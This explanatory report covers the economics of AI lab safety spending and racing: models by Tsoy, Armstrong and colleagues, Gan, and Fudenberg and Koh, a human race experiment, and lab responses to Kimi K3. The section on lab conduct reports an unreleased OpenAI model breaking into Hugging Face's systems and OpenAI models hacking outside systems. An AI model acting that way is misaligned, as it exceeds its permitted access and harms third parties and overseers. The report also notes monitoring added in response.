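*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses the incentives of a lab and of the companies that build products on its AI model. One example is a group of competing travel agencies that all use the same lab's chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency can lose money or damage its reputation. In the basic version of the analysis, the agencies bear all these losses and the lab bears none.

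The lab moves first and decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates its fee with the lab, decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally decides how much to sell. Tsoy measures safety training by the number of examples used. An agency's cost per sale is

*c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β*

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the accident costs, and *k* and *n* are the numbers of examples the agency and the lab use. The lab's examples are less relevant to any one agency than its own, so *ρ* is between 0 and 1. Training reduces accidents faster when *β* is larger.

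Competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others, and most of its gain comes at their expense. With five agencies whose services are moderately interchangeable (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and *β* equal to 1, each agency wants about 53% more safety training than would be best for the industry as a whole. That amount is still about 3% less than would be best for the agencies and their customers together, even before counting the harm accidents do to customers.

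The lab can underinvest in safety because it pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose more safety training would cost the lab $6 million and save the agencies $10 million. If the lab can bargain for half of that saving, its fees rise by only $5 million, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the lab to do the training, but each negotiates its own fee.

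Tsoy briefly considers the case where the agencies could use an open-weight model instead. The lab's fees fall, but its spending on safety doesn't change. The earlier bargaining example shows why. An open model halved the lab's profit on a unit of work from $20 to $10, but the lab still gets half of any gain. A safety improvement that raises *v*, the value of the work to the customer, by $1 therefore earns the lab an extra 50 cents with or without the open model.

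The strongest theoretical objection to the profit-squeeze argument is that a lab decides whether a safety project is worth doing by how much it adds to profit, and a cheap rival can lower total profit without changing that amount. The objection holds as long as the lab can fund the project and keeps its customers. A lab that lost half its customers to an open model would spread the cost of safety work over fewer buyers, and some projects would no longer be profitable. In Tsoy's model, too, the lab invests more when more companies use its AI model.

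Customers who switch to the open model can end up less safe, because they lose the benefit of the lab's safety work and make up for it with their own training only up to the level that is profitable for them. In Tsoy's model, this also means that a cut in the lab's safety work has no effect if the agencies are already adding their own training, because they fill the gap completely.

If a regulator moves part of the existing liability for accidents from the agencies to the lab, the lab raises its fees to cover it and safety stays the same. New liability can raise safety spending, but it also makes the business less profitable, so its overall effect depends on how much of the harm safety training can prevent.

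Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks. The results apply to frequent, fairly small errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, which become rarer as developers add training data. A lab earns higher fees for preventing those errors because its customers would otherwise bear the losses. If an AI model helped someone release a dangerous virus, most of the victims would not be the lab's customers, so preventing the release would add little to *v*. The lab might then pay for this work out of spare profit, in which case the original argument would apply.

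### What the labs earn

Anthropic's prospectus gives the most detailed public view of a frontier lab's finances. The first-quarter figures below are mostly differences between published totals.

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin | Revenue per $1 of computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | About −12% | $1.40 |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion | 19% | $2.08 |
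| July–September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | 15% | $1.72 |

The adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay and non-cash donations. These figures don't show Anthropic's margin on serving customers, because its computing costs also include research and training. An anonymous *Private Company Research Note* cites press reports of leaked documents that put this margin at 40%, probably for 2025, but the evidence is weak.

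Anthropic made an operating loss in the quarter when Kimi K3 appeared, but it gave reasons other than competition from cheap models. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as blaming the loss primarily on $5.0 billion of computing power that it rented at short notice, at well above its usual cost, and on a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

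Price cuts also contributed, lowering revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to an Anthropic estimate reported by Sacra. If customers had used as many tokens at the old prices, the adjusted margin would have been about 18% instead of 15%. But computing costs mattered more. At the old prices and the second quarter's revenue per dollar of computing, Anthropic's computing bill would have been about $1.4 billion lower.

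Chinese competition can explain only part of that $600 million, since US labs were undercutting one another over the same months. Anthropic's growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to customers' disappointment with several Claude models and to a strong competitor from OpenAI.

Anthropic does not appear to be short of cash. According to Sacra, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its operations had brought in $6.6 billion over nine months. In November it set out to sell about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before costs. Losing $600 million in revenue is unlikely to force it to cut safety research.

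Rijo puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and Sacra says $69.8 billion of this falls due within a year. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that about 70% of the value of the contracts disclosed in October was non-cancellable. If cheap models slowed Anthropic's growth for several years, it would still owe this money and would have to save on something else, and safety staff are easier to cut than a data centre contract.

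OpenAI's 2025 accounts predate K3 and show only a large loss. Alphabet does not report profits for its Gemini models separately, and it can pay for them from advertising revenue, so Google is probably the least exposed of the three.

### What the labs spend on safety

No frontier lab appears to publish regular figures for the money, staff or computing power it devotes to safety. Companies normally report research spending as a single total, without listing safety separately. A lab would also have to decide what counts as safety work, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

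OpenAI made the clearest public commitment to safety spending in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

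Chinese competition can't have caused that shortfall, because DeepSeek-V2 came out only in May 2024 and R1 eight months later. At the time, OpenAI was ahead of its Chinese rivals and competing mainly with Google and Anthropic. The shortfall shows that a lab can give safety research too few resources even without a cheap rival, so a similar cut today would not by itself be evidence of a profit squeeze.

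Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, wrote that the staff of their safety team had grown by more than a third in 2023 and by more than a third again by August 2024. This growth also came before R1, and the figures cover only one of the groups at Google that work on safety.

No published figure shows whether Chinese competition has reduced safety spending. The public evidence on margins makes a large effect unlikely so far, at least at Anthropic, where the estimated cost of price cuts is small compared with its cash reserves. There is too little information to judge the effect on smaller or less well-funded labs.

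Even good figures could be hard to interpret, because a lab's safety budget can grow while its share of spending shrinks. Anthropic's computing costs rose from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026. If safety work's share of those costs fell from 5% to 2%, the safety budget would still have risen from about $220 million to $376 million. Whether that is a cut depends on whether safety work needs to grow as fast as the models' capabilities.

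A useful test would compare labs with different exposure to Chinese rivals. It would require OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to report the share of their computing power that they use for safety every quarter. If that share fell at OpenAI and Anthropic but not at Google after a strong open-weight release, the difference would point to a profit squeeze. A fall at all three would suggest another cause, such as a race to build better models.

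## Does a close follower make the leaders race faster? Models and experiments

A frontier lab with plenty of money may still skimp on safety if a rival is close behind, because every month of testing uses up part of its lead. Mathematical models of AI races mostly support this worry when the follower has a real chance of winning. But a cheap follower also makes winning less profitable, which gives the leaders less reason to hurry. Which effect is larger depends on things that are hard to measure, such as how much of the labs' profit comes from being ahead.

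### How close the second team is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

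The teams also feel some enmity towards one another, which is how much each minds losing to a rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the gap between it and the second team. Suppose that gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − 0.3. Winning would then be worth at most *s* − 0.3 to the second team, and letting the leader win would be worth half of *s*. The second team holds back as long as *s* is no more than 0.6, so the leader chooses 0.6, the highest level at which it won't be undercut. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the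 safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80%.

In this version, only the second-place team affects how careful the leader is. That weakens the case that a Chinese lab three months behind is making US labs less careful, because the US labs are much closer to one another. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's frontier models typically came out a week after a rival's. If OpenAI is a few weeks behind Anthropic, OpenAI already limits how careful Anthropic can be, and a lab in fourth place has no effect in this version.

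A rival further behind could push the leader to take more risk than a closer one would, if it minded losing more. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but their reasoning still works if enmity varies. A US rival with a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.2 would let the leader choose a safety level of 0.5, while a foreign rival with a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1 would force it down to 0.3. The follower's attitude is what matters, because the leader is guarding against a follower that will take big risks to win. A Chinese company that mainly wants users and attention might take few such risks, while one working for a government that feared US dominance might take many.

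Adding teams also raises the risk of disaster in most versions of the model. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ/(en)*, where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is enmity and *μ* is the range of possible capabilities. If *μ* and *e* both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 67% with three. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but cutting safety still improves its chances by the same amount.

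Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. If the numbers stay the same but capabilities are public, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 75% with three. Published weights and independent tests show labs one another's capabilities.

Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to the rule that more teams make the race more dangerous. Extra teams can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than taking risks. With capabilities ranging from 0 to 6 and enmity of 0.5, the formula gives a 2.1% chance of disaster with two teams and 0.5% with five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

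In this model, each team chooses its safety level once and a single winner takes everything. Real labs overtake one another every few months and keep selling after they fall behind. A model of frontier labs therefore needs to include the revenue that trailing labs still earn.

### What a month's delay costs a racing lab

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms top human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Moving more slowly gives safety researchers more time to learn before the models become dangerous.

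A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Gan measures this danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the risk in each month. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe, since 1 − *e*^(−1.39) is 0.75.

If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a prize, *Π*, for commercial leadership, and every lab also keeps some other value, *B*. Each month that a lab arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of winning against that rival by *e^k*. Gan sets *k* at 0.075, so a head start of a year multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

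In an example with three equal labs and a prize worth 3*B*, each lab has a one-third chance of winning and an expected value of 2*B*. If one lab delays by a month, its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which lowers its expected value by 0.05*B*, or 2.5%. Waiting a month longer for its money lowers that value by another 0.25%. The total loss is 2.75%, so the lab will slow down only if the delay cuts the total hazard by at least 2.75 percentage points.

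But each lab produces only a third of the hazard. For one lab's delay to cut the total by 2.75 points, a month's delay by all three would have to cut it by 8.25 points. Gan calls this figure the racing hurdle and rounds it to 8.3% a month. With *N* labs and a monthly discount rate of *r*, the hurdle is

*Nr + k(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)*

If the labs could agree on one speed for everyone, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because no lab would lose ground to the others and together they would take account of all the danger. They would then go far more slowly.

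| Case in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95%, the maximum possible | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One speed for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

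These numbers illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and chose *k* to match. The 8.3% therefore follows from these assumptions, not from measurements of how labs behave.

The results also depend heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25% instead of 75%, the hurdle falls to 1.7%, and the one-speed rule cuts the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of *k* makes labs stop at half their computing power, because impatience and the shared hazard alone push them past it.

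Slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If only one lab adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for all three would bring. If every lab instead raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs respond to the lower danger by putting 75% of their computing power into capability research, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%.

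### More rivals, but a smaller prize

Adding a fourth lab raises the hurdle from 8.3% to 10.6%, because each lab now produces a quarter of the hazard instead of a third and faces one more rival. If a Chinese follower were simply a fourth contestant, it would make the US labs race harder.

But a cheap follower also reduces what the winner can earn. Gan doesn't combine the two effects, so the table below uses the formula, with Gan's values for *r* and *k*, to show how they interact.

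| Size of the prize | Hurdle with three labs | Hurdle with four labs |
|---|---|---|
| 3*B* | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| 2.5*B* | 7.6% | 9.7% |
| 1.9*B* | 6.6% | 8.3% |
| 1.5*B* | 5.8% | 7.1% |

A fourth lab leaves the hurdle unchanged if its arrival cuts the prize by 37%, from 3*B* to about 1.9*B*. The labs race harder if the prize falls by less than that and slow down if it falls by more.

The biggest weakness of this calculation is that it gives the fourth lab the same computing power and chance of winning as the others, which the follower may not have. A three-month lag alone reduces a lab's odds against a leader by only about 20% when *k* is 0.075. A shortage of chips and customers' distrust of Chinese suppliers are probably more serious obstacles. If Moonshot can cut the leaders' profits but has little chance of becoming the leader, the three-lab column is the better guide. A fall in the prize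 to 1.9*B* then lowers the hurdle to 6.6%, and the labs slow down.

The calculation also holds *B* fixed, and this assumption may matter as much. *B* is what a lab keeps whether it leads or not, and much of it comes from routine work, where open-weight models have hurt the labs' pricing power most. If *B* halves and the prize stays the same, the hurdle for three labs rises from 8.3% to about 10.8%, even without a new contestant, because labs that earn little from routine work have more reason to fight for the lead and less to lose in a catastrophe. If *Π* and *B* fall in the same proportion, only the extra rival changes the hurdle.

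Gan also considers a version in which every lab adds a fixed amount of danger. With a prize of 3*B*, adding a fourth lab lowers the hurdle slightly, to about 8.0%. Each lab may go a little more slowly, but in the cases Gan calculated, the total risk still rises because there are more labs.

### When publishing research would slow the race

Gan finds that labs would slow to the speed they would keep under a common rule if all of them published their research findings immediately. Every lab would work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead. Gan calls such publication open source, but it goes well beyond releasing a model's weights.

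Sharing also changes how much of the danger each lab takes into account. A lab working in secret can reach its goal a month sooner while adding only a third of the danger that all three labs would add by speeding up a month. When labs share findings, a lab can gain a month only by moving all three forward a month, which adds the full danger. The hurdle falls to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule.

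Real releases differ from this ideal in three ways. First, a lab that publishes late keeps a head start. By Gan's formula, Moonshot's delay of 11 or 12 days in releasing weights would improve a lab's odds by only about 3%. Second, labs keep some research private, including Moonshot's training data and most of the leading US labs' methods. Third, published findings reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

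Chinese releases don't have the effect Gan describes, mainly because of the leaders' secrecy. A US lab can study Kimi K3's weights, but neither Moonshot nor OpenAI can study Claude's. The leaders can still get ahead of one another, so they still have a reason to race. Distillation lets followers learn something from the leaders' models, but only after they are released.

### Whether open weights discourage investment

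Even without shared research, a follower can make a lead less valuable by catching up quickly. This is the basis of Dean Ball's claim that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", which Ball, of OpenAI, made the day after Moonshot announced K3. In a post archived by onusoz (2026), Ball wrote that they "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on things like chips and data centres.

According to cloudmagazin (2026), Ball later clarified that, in his view, open models spread AI to users about as fast as closed ones do but slow progress at the frontier. A lab won't spend billions on its next training run if a free model will soon match the result, he argues, because the lab won't have time to earn the money back.

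Gan's model can't be used to test Ball's argument, because in it every lab's computing power doubles every six months no matter how much the lab earns. A smaller prize in that model changes how labs divide their chips between research and customers, while Ball argues that labs would have fewer chips to divide. Both effects would slow the race, though Ball's also depends on what investors believe.

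Critics replied that sharing knowledge usually speeds up progress. onusoz answered Ball sarcastically that nothing accelerates progress as much as "crony capitalist cartels". The blog essay *Open-source communism* calls it a "significant leap" to conclude that capable open models will lead the big labs to do less research, and says that history gives reasons for doubt. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also questions the claim, and argues that AI policy should deal with fraud and chip smuggling instead of open weights. Paid software survived alongside free programs, which partly supports the critics. But a frontier model costs far more to develop than most software and loses its value much sooner, so the comparison doesn't refute Ball.

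Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly models lose value, using weekly sales on the OpenRouter marketplace from 2024 to 2026. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. Models probably hold their value longer among large corporate customers, which switch less easily.

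At that rate, a lab has little time to recover the cost of a training run. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, with a 60% profit margin on sales, a model's annualised revenue a month after launch must be about 2.6 to 3.1 times its training cost. A model that cost $500 million to train would need annualised revenue of $1.3 billion to $1.55 billion by then. Labs keep investing partly because they reuse data, methods and earlier models in the next version. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this accumulated know-how loses only about 40 to 50% of its value a year.

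Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the best open-weight models closed about half of their capability gap with the frontier. In the study's demand model, a further narrowing of the same size would raise the open-weight alternative's market share from 19% to 39%. If all the closed labs then stopped improving their models, each would lose about 66% of its share in a year instead of 41%.

This means a lab loses more if it stops improving, but it doesn't necessarily make improvement more profitable. In the study's demand model, a lab's gain from a small improvement is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is its market share. If three equal labs each fall from 27% of the market to about 20%, that gain shrinks by about 18%. This supports Ball's claim that open models weaken the incentive to invest, but the effect is moderate and the calculation leaves out market growth.

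Zhang and colleagues also built a game about when labs release models. The research frontier advances steadily, and each month two equal labs decide whether to pay a fixed cost to release a model at the frontier or keep selling their existing one. A lab that is somewhat ahead earns much more than one that is level with its rival, so the labs never release in the same month and instead take turns in the lead.

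The pace depends on what a release costs as a share of the market's annual revenue. At 0.4%, each lab releases six models a year, about a month after its rival. At 0.8%, each releases four a year, about two months after its rival, and at 4%, each releases 1.5 a year. Between 1 and 3%, the game has no stable pattern of this kind, because each lab keeps wanting to change its plan in response to the other.

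If cheap models halved the revenue available to the two labs, a release that had cost 0.4% of revenue would cost 0.8%. By the study's figures, each lab would then make four releases a year instead of six. The labs would have more time to test each model, but the underlying research wouldn't slow, since it moves at a fixed speed in the game.

The game doesn't include the risk of accidents or misuse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that labs release too seldom, because customers would gain more from frequent releases than the labs would earn from them. That conclusion could change if each release carried some danger to the public. The game can help us judge how competition affects the timing of releases, but not how often labs ought to release.

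### When labs can watch each other and respond

In Gan's model, each lab picks a research share and sticks to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time in response to each other. Society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a constant speed, *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is beyond the level society can handle safely, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

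In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. They compare two strategies. A racing firm always goes at top speed. A pacing firm may race while it is behind, but pauses once it is a certain distance beyond the safety line to let safety or its rival catch up. When two pacing firms are level on the safety line, they advance together at speed *g*.

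Whether pacing or racing can last depends on the hazard rate. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, neither firm would keep pacing at a hazard rate below 0.5. Above 1, mutual racing breaks down, because a leader can gain by slowing for a while. Between 0.5 and 1, either strategy can last, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

In one example in this middle range, a leader that races immediately earns 0.3448 for each unit of its current profit. If it slows down and lets its rival draw level, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396, so racing is slightly better. If the leader expected the rival to stop once they were level, slowing down would earn it more. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone.

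A rival that takes more of the leader's profits may make pacing easier to sustain, because when each firm's progress mostly cancels out the other's, the firms gain less from advancing together. The lower limit in this model is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), so if the hazard rate is constant beyond the safety line, raising *β* from 1 to 1.5 cuts that limit from 0.5 to 0.25. The upper limit, (1 − *g*)*α*, doesn't change, so racing can still last over the same range of risks.

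This result would apply to a Chinese follower only if it also feared a disaster and stopped once it caught up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the US and China, but both firms in their model want profit and lose everything in a disaster. A lab that had state backing or thought the danger was exaggerated might keep going, and the leader would then have given up its lead without getting the follower to stop.

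Secrecy also makes pacing harder. In another version of the model, firms can see a rival's new AI model only after the rival deploys it. A longer delay before deployment lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more tempting. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough.

Information makes the race safer in this model but more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because their teams choose once and cannot respond to what they learn. Real labs can respond, so the newer result is probably the better guide. Open weights help by showing everyone what a Chinese lab has released, but they reveal little about the models that US labs are still using only internally. Those models matter more if the closest rivals are US labs.

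### An experiment with people in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points each round, 2.4 to Safe's 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 to Safe's 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or the two split them if they tied.

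Unsafe choices raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. That chance equalled the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of a setback.

The rules strongly rewarded taking at least a little risk. If both players chose Safe for nine rounds, each would get 59 points. If one of them chose Unsafe in just one round, that player would win the race. When the maximum risk of a setback was 60%, that player's expected score was about 103 points, with the risk included. Many participants chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%.

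The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The findings about falling behind came from later analyses of the same data, so they need confirmation from a new experiment.

The clearest of these findings is that people copied their opponents. In the fullest statistical model, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after both players had chosen Safe would have had about a 65% chance if the opponent had chosen Unsafe instead. The link was stronger in simpler models.

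The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. In the fullest model, if both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This effect was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers on average, though partly because Unsafe moves were faster.

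The copying result matters more for frontier labs than the one about falling behind, because the leaders are not behind Moonshot but might cut corners if they saw Moonshot or a US rival doing so. The experiment can't show how strong this effect would be, because its participants were members of the public playing for small rewards. Setbacks in the experiment also hurt only the player who suffered them, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone.

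The experiment also didn't test whether a close follower changes a leader's behaviour, since every participant faced one rival under the same rules. Fernández Domingos and Han could test this by giving one player in each pair a head start of random size. If leaders with a small head start chose Unsafe more often than leaders with a large one, that would be direct evidence that a close follower makes leaders less careful. Another group could compete for a smaller prize to test whether people slow down when winning is worth less, as Gan's model predicts.

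## What labs did about speed and safety rules as rivals closed in

US labs kept releasing models quickly and raising large sums after Chinese rivals came close to them in January 2025 and July 2026. Most of those decisions have other plausible causes. OpenAI and Anthropic also both adopted costly safety measures within months of Kimi K3's release. Rivals have had a clearer effect on the labs' written safety rules, which now depend partly on what other developers do.

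### Release dates after R1 and K3

A lab that fears a rival may launch its next model sooner and test it less. A week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the model was impressive and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

OpenAI did not bring forward o3-mini, its best-known launch of the following days. Altman had written on 17 January, before R1 appeared, that it would ship in about two weeks. OpenAI is more likely to have brought forward deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, which it launched on 2 February for its highest-paying subscribers. It published its safety assessment of the tool on 25 February, when it gave more customers access. Publishing the assessment after the first launch suggests haste, though OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it brought the launch forward.

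In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some safety testers only days to examine new models, after allowing months for earlier ones. It attributed the change to competitive pressure. By then OpenAI faced Google, Meta and xAI as well as DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's R1 model can explain at most part of the change.

The evidence that K3 sped up US releases is weaker. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot announced K3, and Taboga treats the US labs' rapid product releases that month as a response. But eight days is too short to train and test a model, so K3 could at most have led Anthropic to move the launch date.

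Coincidence is also quite likely. Anthropic launched six models between 9 June and 9 November, about one a month. If three labs each launch a model every 30 days, on unrelated dates, the chance that at least one launches in any given eight-day period is about 60% (1 − (22/30)³).

The clearest sign of hurry after K3 came from Alibaba, which promised to publish Qwen3.8's weights before the model was ready to download.

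US development sped up over this period, but Chinese competition may have had little to do with it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers thought much of the acceleration came from AI's help with development, which Anthropic would have had without any rival.

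OpenAI's conduct in August shows that a lab can add safeguards soon after a rival catches up. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI responded on 18 August, 33 days after K3, by announcing several changes to its safety practices, including new monitoring that adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

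OpenAI had been less careful earlier in the year. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had disclosed such an incident by early August, so the warnings almost certainly came before K3. Incidents seem to have changed OpenAI's safety practices more than its gap with Moonshot did.

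### Investment after the releases

Spending grew after R1, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled in a year. If open-weight models deter investment, as Dean Ball argues, spending should have slowed after R1 or K3.

Investors were just as willing to fund the labs after K3. Basu reports that in late September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News. That was well above the amount implied by its estimated price range earlier that month.

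These sums rule out a collapse in funding, but they don't show what investors would have paid if K3 had never appeared. Nathan Lambert agrees with Ball about the direction of the effect, but wrote in Interconnects that it would not be strong enough to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from ranking among the most valuable companies. The evidence is consistent with Lambert's milder claim.

Competition may also have raised spending, because a lab whose lead is shrinking may buy more chips to restore it. Revenue figures combine this effect with the one Ball describes and with growth in customer demand.

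### China as a reason for speed

Executives have cited China when arguing against rules that would slow them down. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek showed the US lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It also asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued for slower development but against stopping. He wrote in November 2026 that a pause was infeasible and undesirable because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also cited AI's benefits and his belief that labs can build it safely.

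The same essay answers the objection that China would overtake labs that slowed down. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the US has other ways to restrain China and that its lead is long enough for reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills on chips that would help preserve that lead.

Statements like these are weak evidence of what sets a lab's schedule. US lab executives can use warnings about China to argue for lighter rules at home or tighter controls on their competitors' chips, so they have reason to issue such warnings whether or not they watch Moonshot closely.

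### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced in the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend.

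Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if January's progress was unsatisfactory. Better protection for the weights also matters in the race with China, because a thief who copied them could immediately erase Anthropic's lead.

Anthropic took other steps that may set it back more. It paused general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, which screen requests and answers for misuse, and the pause delayed some launches. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Several of its most senior capabilities leads were among them.

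Anthropic also began experimenting with waiting periods. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

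The two judgments are about different things. The delay sets back one training run, and so probably one product, by six weeks. But Anthropic's other research continues with help from its existing models, so most of the progress towards dangerous capabilities is not delayed.

In the same modelling, waiting periods delay AI more if a lab applies them to every new model. The table shows how much later AI would reach three milestones. The first two columns give the AI Futures Project's estimates, and the last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

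| Waiting period before a new model can help with AI research | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for all US labs | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The total delay can exceed the waiting period because a lab has to wait again after each new model. The delay is limited because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result does not independently confirm the group's. They point out that Amodei has written about the value of gaining "an extra year or two", and that this proposal would gain less than that.

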